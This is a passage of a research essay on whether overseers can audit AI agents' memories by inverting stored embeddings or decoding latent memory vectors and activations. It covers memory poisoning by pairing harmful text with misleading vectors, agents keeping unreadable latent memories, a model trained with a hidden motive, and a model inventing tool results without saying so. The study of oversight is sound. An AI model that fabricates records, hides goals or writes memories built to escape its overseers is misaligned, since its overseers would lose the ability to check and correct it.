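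Research systems follow the same pattern. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores each note with keywords, tags and a short description, all written by a language model. In *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025), each memory combines natural language, vectors and information about time.

Some agents keep plain text and don't need vectors to find it. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude reads and writes files that the developer's application stores. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes notes Claude writes for itself between coding sessions. According to OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, ChatGPT uses details users have asked it to remember and information from past chats.

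| System | Text | Embedding | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | In the same database or another | Facts as text |
| Letta | Stored passage | Same record | Passage, tags, time and scores |
| A-MEM | Note, keywords, tags, description | Same record | Text with keywords and description |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Files | None | Contents of the files |
| Hosted search on embeddings alone | On the customer's own machine | On the host's servers | Text from the customer's machine |

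In 2023, Morris and colleagues described the arrangement in the last row, in which the host has only vectors but the customer still has the text.

If a memory comes back to the agent as text, the overseer can read that text where it is stored or log it as it enters the prompt. The prompts that *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses to study Mem0 and A-MEM contain the retrieved memories in ordinary words. With Anthropic's tool, the developer's application carries out every request to read or write a file, so it can log them all. The overseer would have no such text to read if a model wrote a vector and later read it directly.

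The text may still be hard to get if it is encrypted or stored on a supplier's servers, or hard to understand if the agent uses private abbreviations. Inversion doesn't help with abbreviations, since at best it returns the same words.

### Text that someone deleted or withheld

Deleting a memory normally deletes its vector too. In MongoDB's setup for Mem0, the delete command removes the whole record, and the update command replaces the text and recomputes the embedding. Inversion would therefore help only when a vector remains without its text. An old backup might contain such a vector, or a memory might have been deleted from Mem0's SQL database but not from its vector database. Some organisations may also keep only the vectors on purpose. Elaasar and Lopes give the example of data minimisation policies, which require an organisation to keep only the personal data it needs.

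Even then, a copy of the text may exist. Mem0 keeps a history of each memory, with the wording before and after every change. In MongoDB's setup, this history is in a separate local database, so deleting a memory may leave its history behind, although a full reset erases both. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted ChatGPT memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. It also warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. An overseer should check these places before spending days training an inverter.

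When a new note arrives in A-MEM, the language model may rewrite the keywords, tags and description of related older notes. If an implementation doesn't recompute the older notes' embeddings, they still reflect the earlier wording, and inversion might recover a keyword that the record no longer contains. Nobody appears to have tried this. The combined text behind each embedding would often be long enough to make an exact reconstruction unlikely.

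Sometimes another party has the text. Suppose a supplier gives an auditor a million vectors and the texts that supposedly go with them. The auditor can embed every text and match the results to the vectors. If 999,990 vectors have a match, only ten are left to invert. Matching requires the encoder, and without it inversion recovers little more than the subject of a note.

How much of those ten notes the auditor could read has to be inferred from privacy experiments. Short facts such as "User prefers aisle seats" should be among the easier cases, since Vec2Text recovered most of the short Quora questions exactly. Letta's hosted agents all use OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the encoder that leaked most in Elaasar and Lopes's tests. They trained the two models for that encoder in about 13 and 48 hours on five graphics cards. An auditor could use the same two models for many hosted Letta agents.

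### Checking that a text and a vector belong together

A stored vector may not be the embedding of the text beside it. With turbopuffer's embedding option, for instance, a developer can supply a vector instead of having the service compute it, so a program could pair any text with any vector. Vector search compares only vectors, but the agent receives only the text. Someone with write access could therefore give a harmful instruction a vector close to those of common questions about payments, and the instruction would reach the prompt much more often than it would with its own embedding.

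The overseer can detect this without inversion by re-embedding the stored text and checking whether its similarity to the stored vector is 1, apart from rounding. This takes one encoder call per record. Letta's records name the encoder and its settings, which is most of the information the check requires.

A lower score doesn't prove tampering, because the encoder may have changed. If a turbopuffer customer picks a new embedding model, only later writes use it, and the older vectors stay as they were until the customer reloads the data. Two unrelated encoders may give the same text vectors with a similarity close to zero. For random directions in 1,536 dimensions, the typical similarity is only about 0.03, positive or negative. Letta fixes the encoder for hosted agents, and users who run Letta themselves have to export, delete and re-insert all memories to change it, which embeds them all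 again. An old encoder is therefore a less likely explanation for a failed check in Letta.

Chunking can also cause a mismatch. If the software split a report into three pieces and embedded each one, the vector of the first piece won't match the embedding of the whole report, so the overseer has to split the text in the same places.

In A-MEM, the overseer also has to reassemble the right text. Xu and colleagues compute each embedding from four fields joined together:

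$$e_i=f\big(\mathrm{concat}(c_i,K_i,G_i,X_i)\big)$$

Here $c_i$ is the original content, $K_i$ the keywords, $G_i$ the tags and $X_i$ the description. Embedding only the content, or joining the fields in a different order, would give almost every record a score below 1. Mem0's records in MongoDB contain two versions of each text, one of them with its words reduced to dictionary forms for keyword search. The overseer has to choose the version that the software embedded.

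The pattern of failures should help identify the cause. The patterns below follow from how embeddings work, but no study has measured them in agent memories.

| Cause | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| New encoder | Every record before a certain date fails, often by a wide margin |
| Different chunking | Long texts fail and short ones pass |
| Wrong fields or separators | Nearly every record fails |
| Fields rewritten without re-embedding | Only notes with later changes fail, often by a little |
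| One altered text or vector | One record fails while similar records of the same age pass |

The overseer can again use known notes to set the threshold. The choice matters in a large store, because if 0.1% of sound records fall below the threshold, a million of them produce 1,000 false alarms.

A record can pass the check even if its text has been edited. Mem0's update command recomputes the embedding, so a record still passes after someone uses the command to change "Marta" to "Maria". The company could detect such edits by saving a cryptographic hash of each text (a short code that changes if any character does) somewhere the editor can't reach. Comparing hashes also requires no encoder.

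If a record fails and none of the innocent causes explains the failure, inverting its vector could show what kind of text it came from. A vector built to match payment questions would probably decode to text about payments. The overseer could learn much the same by running likely questions against the store and seeing which return the record.

### What a million records would cost

The number of encoder calls varies widely between methods. Fifty rounds of Vec2Text take about 50 calls per record with greedy correction and up to 3,200 with a beam of eight. The estimates below assume a million records of 32 tokens each, OpenAI's listed price of $0.10 per million tokens for ada-002, and turbopuffer's limit for new customers of 2 million tokens a minute per model.

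| Task | Texts to embed | Tokens | Encoder fees | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare vectors with 20 topic names | 20 | Under 1,000 | Under 1 cent | Under a second |
| Re-embed every stored text | 1 million | 32 million | $3.20 | 16 minutes |
| Invert, 5 greedy rounds | 5 million | 160 million | $16 | 80 minutes |
| Invert, 50 greedy rounds | 50 million | 1.6 billion | $160 | 13 hours |
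| Invert, 50 rounds with a beam of 8 | 3.2 billion | 102 billion | $10,240 | 36 days |

The fees don't cover running the inverter. At the speed Zhuang and colleagues reached with the widest search on one H100, inverting a million records would take 4,000 hours, or 167 days. A company with a hundred H100s could finish in under two days, but few auditors have that many.

Elaasar and Lopes timed a much shorter search. Reconstructing 800 texts in up to five greedy rounds took them about 25 minutes when the encoder ran on their own graphics card, and 55 to 60 minutes when they called a commercial encoder over the internet. A million records would take 22 days at the faster rate and 48 to 52 days at the slower ones. Even with the local encoder, their program took about 70 times as long per draft as Zhuang and colleagues' program. Zhuang and colleagues' faster processor explains part of the gap,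 but the main reason is probably that Elaasar and Lopes processed fewer texts at once. It should therefore be possible to reduce their times a lot.

An overseer could also run a few rounds on every record and run the full wide search only on the interesting ones. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, five rounds achieved 77% of the BLEU score. Running the full search on 1,000 selected records would cost about $10 in encoder fees and take four hours.

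### Sorting records by topic first

The overseer can sort the vectors by topic to choose which records to reconstruct. Comparing a million vectors of 1,536 numbers with the embeddings of 20 topic names takes about 31 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. This requires no training and no text from the agent, provided the overseer can still embed the topic names.

However, the results can be poor. Jha and colleagues found a correct topic this way for at most 38% of tweets. A classifier trained on labelled examples can do much better, at least on easier tasks. In the sentiment test for Eguard, such a classifier was 94% accurate on unprotected vectors.

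Chen and colleagues trained small neural networks on the harder task of deciding from stored vectors whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The networks were right 74.5% of the time with ada-002's vectors and 60.5% with GTR's, compared with 40.5% for random vectors. Each result comes from 200 test examples, so it could easily be off by six or seven points. Adding noise at a scale of 0.01 lowered the ada-002 result to 67% and left the GTR result unchanged. A classifier may therefore keep working on vectors that are too noisy for a simple inverter.

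None of these experiments sorted an agent's notes by topic. An overseer who has the logs could label a few hundred notes, train a classifier on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest.

Even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms when the topic is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the million records concern a supplier under investigation, and that the classifier correctly labels 95% of the relevant records and 95% of the others. It finds 950 of the records about the supplier, but also flags 49,950 others. The full search on all 50,900 would take about eight and a half days on one H100, compared with 167 days for the full million, but only about one in 54 of the reconstructions would concern the supplier.

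### How far an overseer can trust a reconstruction

The errors that matter most to an overseer often involve only a word or two. Such errors barely change scores based on shared words, so Chhikara and colleagues also have a language model compare each test answer with the correct one. An overseer reconstructing text from a vector has no original to give such a judge, so the main warning sign is a low cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the target embedding.

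Averages from experiments by Morris and colleagues show that a similarity of 0.98 or 0.99 guarantees little. All four rows use Vec2Text, and the three 0.99 results come from 50 rounds with beam search.

| Text | Encoder | Average similarity | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 32 tokens | GTR | 0.99 | 99 | 92.0% |
| Web passages, 32 tokens | ada-002 | 0.99 | 96 | 60.9% |
| Web passages, about 81 tokens | ada-002 | 0.99 | 84 | 8.0% |
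| Hospital notes, 32 tokens | GTR | 0.98 | 81 | 26.0% |

On the BEIR collections, the average similarity never fell below 0.95, even for news articles, where token F1 was only 52. A reconstruction can therefore come very close to the target vector and still get much of the wording wrong. Although low similarity is a clear sign of an unreliable reconstruction, high similarity gives little assurance that the wording is right unless it reaches 1.

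Inversion recovers names and numbers less accurately when the overseer has less access. With ALGEN, which translates the vectors using up to 1,000 known pairs of texts and vectors, Chen and colleagues recovered organisations with an F1 score of 28 to 34, depending on the encoder. Countries, cities and states scored between 11 and 22, and plain numbers between 7 and 29. An auditor tracing a payment of 900 euros would usually get the wrong amount or none.

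A reconstruction can also change what a sentence is about. In one example from Elaasar and Lopes, the original question is about early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults. The reconstruction has the right disease but leaves out the adults and adds a question about treatment. In another, a question about managing a distributed engineering team becomes one about managing a remote team, with no mention of engineering. Some of their examples fall outside the length range of the main test, so they illustrate the errors but don't show how common the errors are. In an agent's memory, a change like the one in the diabetes question could turn a note that someone asked about a payment into a note that someone asked for the payment.

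Negation may be the most dangerous case. "Marta approved the payment" and "Marta has not approved the payment" share most of their words but have opposite consequences for Marta. No published experiment appears to have measured how often inversion drops or adds a "not". Chen and colleagues' classifier scored 74.5%, well above the result for random vectors, which suggests that embeddings contain some information about contradiction. This result doesn't show that an inverter uses that information.

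Testing a doubtful word by swapping it and re-embedding the sentence works well if the rest of the reconstruction is right. Otherwise, two errors can hide each other. Let $\delta_o$ be the shift in the vector caused by the other errors, and $\delta_n$ the further shift caused by the wrong name. The version with the right name is $\|\delta_o\|$ away from the target, and the version with the wrong name is $\|\delta_o+\delta_n\|$ away. The wrong name comes out closer whenever

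$$2\,\delta_o\cdot\delta_n<-\|\delta_n\|^2$$

which means that the two shifts partly cancel. Between unrelated errors, this should be rare in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But Vec2Text's beam search keeps whichever drafts are closest to the target, so it favours combinations of errors that cancel. The overseer should therefore keep correcting until the similarity reaches 1, and treat a comparison between two imperfect sentences as a weak hint.

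Average accuracy can also mislead an overseer who searches the reconstructions for one person. Suppose a store has 1,000 notes that name Maria and 20,000 that name Marta. Suppose Vec2Text recovers 89% of full names, as it did in the hospital notes, but changes Marta to Maria in 1% of Marta's notes. A search for Maria then returns 890 notes that name her and 200 that name Marta, so 18% of the results are wrong. This share is larger for people who appear in fewer notes.

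A reconstruction with a similarity below 1 is therefore a reason to look further, for example in the firm's payment records, but it is too weak to support an accusation by itself. A reconstruction that reproduces the vector exactly is nearly as good as the stored text, but it still shows only what the agent's software embedded. In Mem0's case, that is a language model's summary, which may be wrong.

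### No direct test of inversion for oversight

Every recovery rate above comes from research on privacy or on inversion in general, and no published study appears to have tested whether inversion helps anyone oversee an agent. The results make it plausible that an overseer could read many short notes from their embeddings, but any estimate of how much this would help is an inference.

The published scores also don't show how often a reconstruction names the wrong person, or includes an approval that never happened, among the records that look suspicious enough to act on. An overseer would need to know this rate most. Those records may well be unusual, and inversion tends to be less accurate on unusual records.

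A direct test wouldn't be hard to set up. Researchers could take an agent with complete logs, hide the text of its memories and ask auditors who approved which payments. One group would get reconstructions with their similarity scores, and another would get only the topic of each record. Researchers could then check the answers against the logs to measure how often each group was right, and how often the reconstructions led an auditor to blame the wrong person.

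## Could overseers read vectors that a model learned to write for itself?

On present evidence, overseers could often tell what a vector that a model wrote for itself is about, but they couldn't trust the details or check them exactly. Here, a "latent memory vector" is one that a model writes and later reads directly, without computing it from a text. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) uses "latent memory" more broadly, for anything an agent carries in its internal representations, including compressed text.

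Suppose the bookkeeping agent works through the Lisbon printer's invoices and saves a few vectors to use next month instead of writing a note. These vectors might encode Marta's approval, a suspicion about the printer, a habit of checking its invoices twice, or a mixture of these.

### What inversion relies on

Embedding inversion relies on an unlimited supply of texts paired with their vectors, a way to test each guess, and an original input written in ordinary language.

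An encoder accepts any text, so Morris and colleagues could make 5 million training pairs of text and embedding. A developer could also run an agent through millions of tasks and save each latent memory with the transcript that led to it. A decoder trained on these pairs could learn which parts of a transcript the vector preserves, but it couldn't learn from them how to report a plan or suspicion that no transcript states.

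Re-embedding works because the encoder takes text as its input. The part of an agent that writes latent memories takes the model's internal state instead. Suppose an agent stores a vector after an afternoon of processing invoices, and an overseer guesses that it means "The agent distrusts the printer". Giving the model only that sentence would produce a different internal state, so the resulting vector would probably differ from the stored one even if the sentence described it perfectly. Rerunning the original transcript should reproduce the stored vector, but that only confirms where the vector came from.

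Reconstructing text from an embedding also has one right answer, the text that produced it. A latent memory vector may have several good descriptions, or no complete one. Exact match, BLEU and token F1 can't score these descriptions because they all need an original text for comparison.

| | Stored embedding | Latent memory vector |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | Any number of texts with their vectors | Any number of transcripts with vectors, but no text of the memory itself |
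| Test of a guess | Re-embed it and compare | No exact test |
| Right answer | The source text | Possibly several descriptions, possibly none |

### How agents write and read latent memories

MemGen, a system that Zhang, Fu and Yan (2025) describe in *MemGen*, writes memories while the agent is working. A language model with fixed weights does the reasoning. At punctuation marks such as commas and full stops, a trained "trigger" decides whether the model needs a memory. If it does, a "weaver", which is a small set of extra weights attached to the same model, turns the model's hidden states so far into a fixed number of vectors:

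$$M=\mathcal W(h_1,\dots,h_{j-1}),\qquad M\in\mathbb R^{K\times d}$$

Each $h$ is the model's internal vector for one token, $K$ is the number of memory vectors and $d$ is the dimension of each. The software puts the memory vectors in front of the model's own hidden states, and the model continues writing. The weaver's weights store what the agent has learned from earlier tasks.

The overall training objective is the agent's success at its tasks, and nothing in it requires a memory to correspond to a sentence. MemGen improved results by up to 31.7% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. MemGen makes its vectors on demand and doesn't store them, so an overseer would have to log them as they appeared. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier systems that store experience as latent vectors, and these systems required changing the language model's own weights.

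*NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps its vectors, but it computes them from text, turning each chunk of 128 tokens into 15 vectors. A decoder first learns to repeat a text. Training then replaces the opening blocks of the text with vectors, one block at a time, and the encoder learns to write vectors from which the decoder can still repeat the words they replaced.

With the Qwen3-8B model, each vector has 4,096 numbers. At 4 bits per number, 15 vectors take up about 30 kilobytes, roughly fifty times as much as the text. But they save space in the language model's input, where the memory occupies 15 positions instead of 128.

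Everything inversion relies on is available for NextMem's vectors, and the developer has a decoder from the start. NextMem therefore shows that a vector memory can be designed to be readable, but not how to read one whose content was never text.

*Memorilla* (2026) describes a system between these two. A frozen encoder turns documents, or an agent's past turns, into representations that the system stores once. For each new query, a trained module reads the store and produces "soft memory tokens", vectors that the language model receives alongside the query's words. An overseer could match the stored representations to logged turns by re-encoding the turns. But the soft tokens that reach the language model also depend on the query, and they need not match any words.

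Developers have a reason to adopt such designs. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, an agent with Memorilla completed 37.5% of new games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25.0% when the same agent had its full history as text.

### Decoding vectors that no text produced

Two studies decode vectors that did not come directly from a text, although both use the embedding space of an ordinary encoder. *ctELM*, from January 2026, trained a Llama model to take the embedding of a clinical-trial abstract in place of a token. The training used about 190,000 abstracts and five tasks, such as reproducing an abstract or listing the differences between two trials. The model's reconstructions of unseen abstracts, which averaged about 300 tokens, had a similarity of up to 0.87 to the originals. The best version of Vec2Text reached 0.82, though with a much smaller language model.

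The researchers then averaged the embeddings of randomly chosen pairs of trials and decoded the results. Two medically trained members of the team tried to tell the generated abstracts from real ones. They mistook the generated abstract for the real one in 44% of 50 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With Vec2Text's abstracts, they made that mistake in one of 50 pairs, even though Vec2Text worked from unaltered embeddings.

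This result is useful for designing new trials, but it is a warning to overseers, because these abstracts describe trials that never took place. A decoder trained only on clinical trials would probably describe the bookkeeping agent's memory as a clinical trial.

Another ctELM experiment gives better evidence that the decoded text depends on the vector. The researchers trained a linear classifier to separate embeddings of trials with male and female subjects, and used the direction $v$ perpendicular to its dividing plane. They shifted other embeddings along this direction and rescaled them to length 1:

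$$e'=\frac{e+\alpha v}{\|e+\alpha v\|}$$

As $\alpha$ moved towards 1 or −1, the sex of the subjects described in the decoded abstracts changed. The same method also changed their ages. So the decoder responded correctly to a known change in the vectors, even though the changed vectors did not come from any abstract.

An overseer could adapt this test to latent memories. The developer would have the agent handle many approved and refused payments, find the direction that separates the resulting memories, and shift the memory of an approved payment along it toward the refusals. If the decoder works, its description should change from an approval to a refusal. The test only covers properties that the overseer thought of in advance and can label, and a secret plan is unlikely to be among them.

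*The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, September 2026) used more than 62 hours of recordings of the magnetic fields around one person's brain, made while the person listened to Sherlock Holmes stories. The researchers trained a network to use the recordings to predict the embedding that OpenAI's ada encoder produces for each sentence, then gave the predicted embeddings to Vec2Text.

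The reconstructed sentences had a BERTScore of 83 out of 100, compared with about 82 when noise replaced the brain recording. Landau and colleagues report a gain of 1.2 points over this control, or 6 points when they compared the sentences by embedding similarity. The method reconstructed "That will do" as "Yes! That's cool", and a sentence about a figure standing on a rock against the sky as one about a charred cliff near Melbourne.

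Without the control, 83 would look good. A study of latent memories would need the same control, because a decoder can write fluent text from any vector. Landau and colleagues also had the true sentence for every recording, for both training and scoring, while an overseer of latent memories would have no such reference text.

### Putting a model's activations into words

Activations are the internal vectors a language model computes as it processes each token. They are probably the well-studied vectors most similar to latent memory vectors, since MemGen's weaver uses them directly as input.

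One way to decode activations is to train a second model to answer questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentQA, a version of this approach that Pan and colleagues developed. They instructed a model to, for example, bring quantum mechanics into its next reply, then took activations from the conversation. The instruction supplied the correct answers for training the second model.

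*Activation Oracles* (2025) extends the idea to a more general decoder. The oracle receives a question in ordinary language, activations in place of placeholder tokens, and the number of the layer they came from. The paper's tests include recovering secret words from models trained to hide them.

An overseer could ask such a decoder whether a memory concerns a payment, but the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Given activations from a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

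Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither questions nor known answers in its main training stage. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

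$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

$\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that the target model had read, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

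A developer could in principle train an NLA on latent memories, because the main stage requires only the vectors. The reconstructor would replace re-embedding, but it is a much weaker check. If the activations have length 1 and an average of zero, an FVE of 0.7 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.85, and Vec2Text's drafts could still get facts wrong at much higher similarities. The reconstructor is also a trained estimator rather than the function that made the vector, so even a perfect description wouldn't score 1.

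NLAs can nevertheless help an auditor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a Claude model trained to pursue a hidden motive. Without access to the training data that implanted the motive, AI auditors found it in 12 to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% with other tools.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a Qwen model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without saying so. Some NLA descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records". An overseer might therefore be able to tell from an agent's activations that it made up a record in its memory, even if the record's text looks genuine.

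### How much of a description is invented

An NLA's reconstructor distinguishes descriptions of unrelated activations much better than similar descriptions of one activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used a released NLA to rebuild vectors from descriptions and measured how close they were to the original activation. The right description gave a closer vector than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against a rival version with one false claim, it gave the closer vector in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons. Chance would be 50%, and the standard error is 6.7 points, so this second result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

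An overseer would have the same difficulty with Marta and Maria. The reconstructor could easily tell a memory about a payment from one about holidays, but it might not help the overseer decide who approved the payment. The study covers one NLA and treats the verbaliser's description as the true one, so the rate may differ in other setups.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the same gap in another way. They gave a language model only the descriptions from four released NLAs and asked it about the original texts' topic, tense, names and similar properties. It answered 79 to 86% of the questions correctly. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time.

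Yet between 76% and 93% of the claims in those descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives the wrong names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", though it does convey that the text is about someone's real name and captures some of the surname's spelling.

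This measure compares claims with the text, so it would also count a correct report of the model's private reasoning as unsupported. The true share of invented claims may be lower. But the wrong names for Jonn Hart are plainly errors.

More training may not reduce unsupported claims. In three models that Lek and colleagues trained, these claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in Claude models. Both results are possible because the training rewards any wording that improves reconstruction, which can include a made-up name of the right kind.

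An overseer can filter out some errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about specific details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. If a model's memory consists of 15 vectors, the overseer could decode each one and trust mainly the claims that recur. This would miss anything recorded in only one vector.

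Another remedy is to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Bazzani and Mossing did this for 50 additional training steps, using a language model to check descriptions against the source text, and accuracy improved substantially. Earlier, when they had applied the reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The method also needs a text to check claims against. A transcript could settle whether Marta approved the payment, but not whether the agent distrusts the printer.

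Reading a whole memory store this way would take a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a million memories of 15 vectors each would take 7.5 billion tokens. The overseer could read a sample instead, or filter the memories first with a classifier that needs less compute, as with ordinary embeddings.

### Testing a description by its effects

When a memory vector has no source text, an overseer can test whether a description of it accounts for what the agent does. The overseer makes a vector from the description, swaps it in for the original, and checks whether the agent behaves the same way.

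The overseer runs the agent on a set of tasks with its original memory and records its actions. A decoder then describes the memory, and a reconstructor turns the description into a replacement vector. The overseer repeats the tasks with the replacement, keeping everything else the same, including any random choices. If the description captured what matters for those tasks, the agent should act as before.

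The test needs a control with an empty memory, because the agent may not be using the memory at all. Let $a(\hat m)$ be the share of tasks on which the agent acts as before with the replacement, and $a(0)$ the share with no memory. One possible score is

$$s=\frac{a(\hat m)-a(0)}{1-a(0)}$$

Suppose the agent acts as before on 94% of tasks with the replacement and on 70% with no memory. The score is then 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. Without the no-memory comparison, the 94% would overstate how well the replacement works. The overseer should also test a description of an unrelated memory, which ought to score close to zero.

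*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two models that reason in vectors before answering. On logic problems, the models could almost always give the same final answer without those vectors. A test that only compared answers would therefore pass any description of an unused vector, even a wrong one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a related test with edited descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot and had apparently planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and substituted it for the original, but the rhyme didn't change. When they did the same in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, the model consistently produced "mouse".

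They had more success with Opus when they kept the original activation and added only the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the edited and unedited descriptions:

$$h'=h+\alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z)$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The subtraction cancels errors that the reconstructor makes in both vectors. The method worked in about half of the attempts, and some of the resulting lines were odd. A failed replacement is weak evidence against a description, because the reconstruction may be poor or the model may also store the plan elsewhere.

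In a stronger example, a user asked for an odd number, but the system instructions indicated a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus choose odd numbers more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the situation and not just which word it favoured. The researchers caution that the behaviour in this example was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

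For a latent memory, the overseer could edit one claim in the description at a time and rebuild the vector. If changing "Marta" to "Maria" makes the agent name Maria as the approver, that is evidence that the original memory contained "Marta". Replacing the memory with a vector rebuilt from the whole unedited description can't show this, because the description may pass the test even if it contains invented details that don't affect behaviour. The overseer should also paraphrase the description before rebuilding the vector, in case the decoder and reconstructor have developed a private code. Paraphrasing made little difference in Denamganaï's test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found little sign of a code.

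MemGen used a simpler test, removing particular latent vectors and observing which kinds of failure became more common. Some vectors supported planning, while others supported tool use or keeping track of a long task. This test can identify a memory's function without revealing its contents.

Testing on a limited set of tasks cannot rule out a memory that matters only in rare circumstances. If the agent has learned to pay the printer without approval on the last Friday of the year, a description that omits this could still get a perfect score in tests on every other day.

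### Is access to every number enough?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control* that AI systems are "white boxes" to their developers. Developers can easily read and change a network's internal values, and training can adjust all of its weights. Nobody has comparable access to a human brain. The essay is about AI systems in general, but its argument extends to the vectors an agent writes to memory. Developers can inspect these vectors like any other internal value, so they can train a decoder on them, test the effect of changing them, or train the agent to write memories that a decoder can read.

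Others doubt that such access is enough. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines agents that think and remember in "neuralese", vectors that carry far more information than text. To learn what the agents are thinking, people must ask them for a translation or rely on limited interpretability tools. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) similarly says that when models feed their hidden states back in as input, these vectors have "no inherent textual interpretation". For memory, the worry is that training for task success will favour whatever vectors work best, whether or not people can express what they contain.

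Both sides can agree that the developer has every number, but they disagree about whether the developer can reliably explain what the numbers mean, and whether that will remain possible as training continues. It is also unclear how much performance developers would give up to keep memory readable. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of systems whose agents exchange vectors, describes a compromise in which agents use ordinary language for anything people need to oversee and vectors for intermediate signals. This would keep long-term memory readable only if it counted as something people need to oversee.

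Research on embeddings offers some support for the white-box view. Vec2Text recovered most short passages from one search encoder's vectors after earlier decoders had failed, even though developers don't train such encoders to make their vectors readable. A latent memory that is unreadable today may also become readable with a better decoder. Zhuang and colleagues found BERT's averaged vectors much easier to invert than its single-token ones, so a developer who controls how an agent writes its memory could choose the more readable form.

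But the same research shows that reconstruction depends heavily on the re-embedding test. Vec2Text lost nearly all its exact matches when the corrector had the complete target vector but not the draft's embedding. An overseer reading a latent memory is in a similar position, with access to every number but no exact way to compare a guess with the target. Search encoders also learn from text, whereas training an agent's memory on task rewards does less to keep its vectors close to language.

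Evidence from latent reasoning is mixed too. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that averaged blocks of latent vectors corresponded closely to the steps of a similar model that reasoned in words, and described the vectors as faithful, compressed encodings. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) reports that agents' latent steps are readable and specific to the question. It measures readability by how close each latent vector's direction is to that of a word in the model's vocabulary, with random vectors as a baseline. A vector can score well on this measure by pointing towards "approve" without showing who approved what.

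When latent vectors were necessary for a correct answer, *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* recovered the expected reasoning in up to 65 to 93% of cases. A method that wasn't given the expected reasoning found a verified explanation for most correct answers, but only for a minority of wrong ones, which are the cases overseers care most about. A missing explanation could still serve as a warning, since it was more common when the model had made a mistake.

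These results don't settle whether memory drifts away from language under longer training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs still worked, with little loss in variance explained, on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained for. Heavy training for a private memory might change the vectors much more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also think some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, and they are unsure whether NLAs would detect it.

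Researchers could measure drift directly by starting with an agent whose latent memories a decoder describes well, then training the agent on long tasks with no reward for readability. At regular intervals, they would train a new decoder and repeat the replacement test. If the scores stayed high, that would support Belrose and Pope's argument about access to the vectors. If the scores fell despite the new decoders while the agent's performance rose, the agent would be relying on content that the available methods couldn't put into words.
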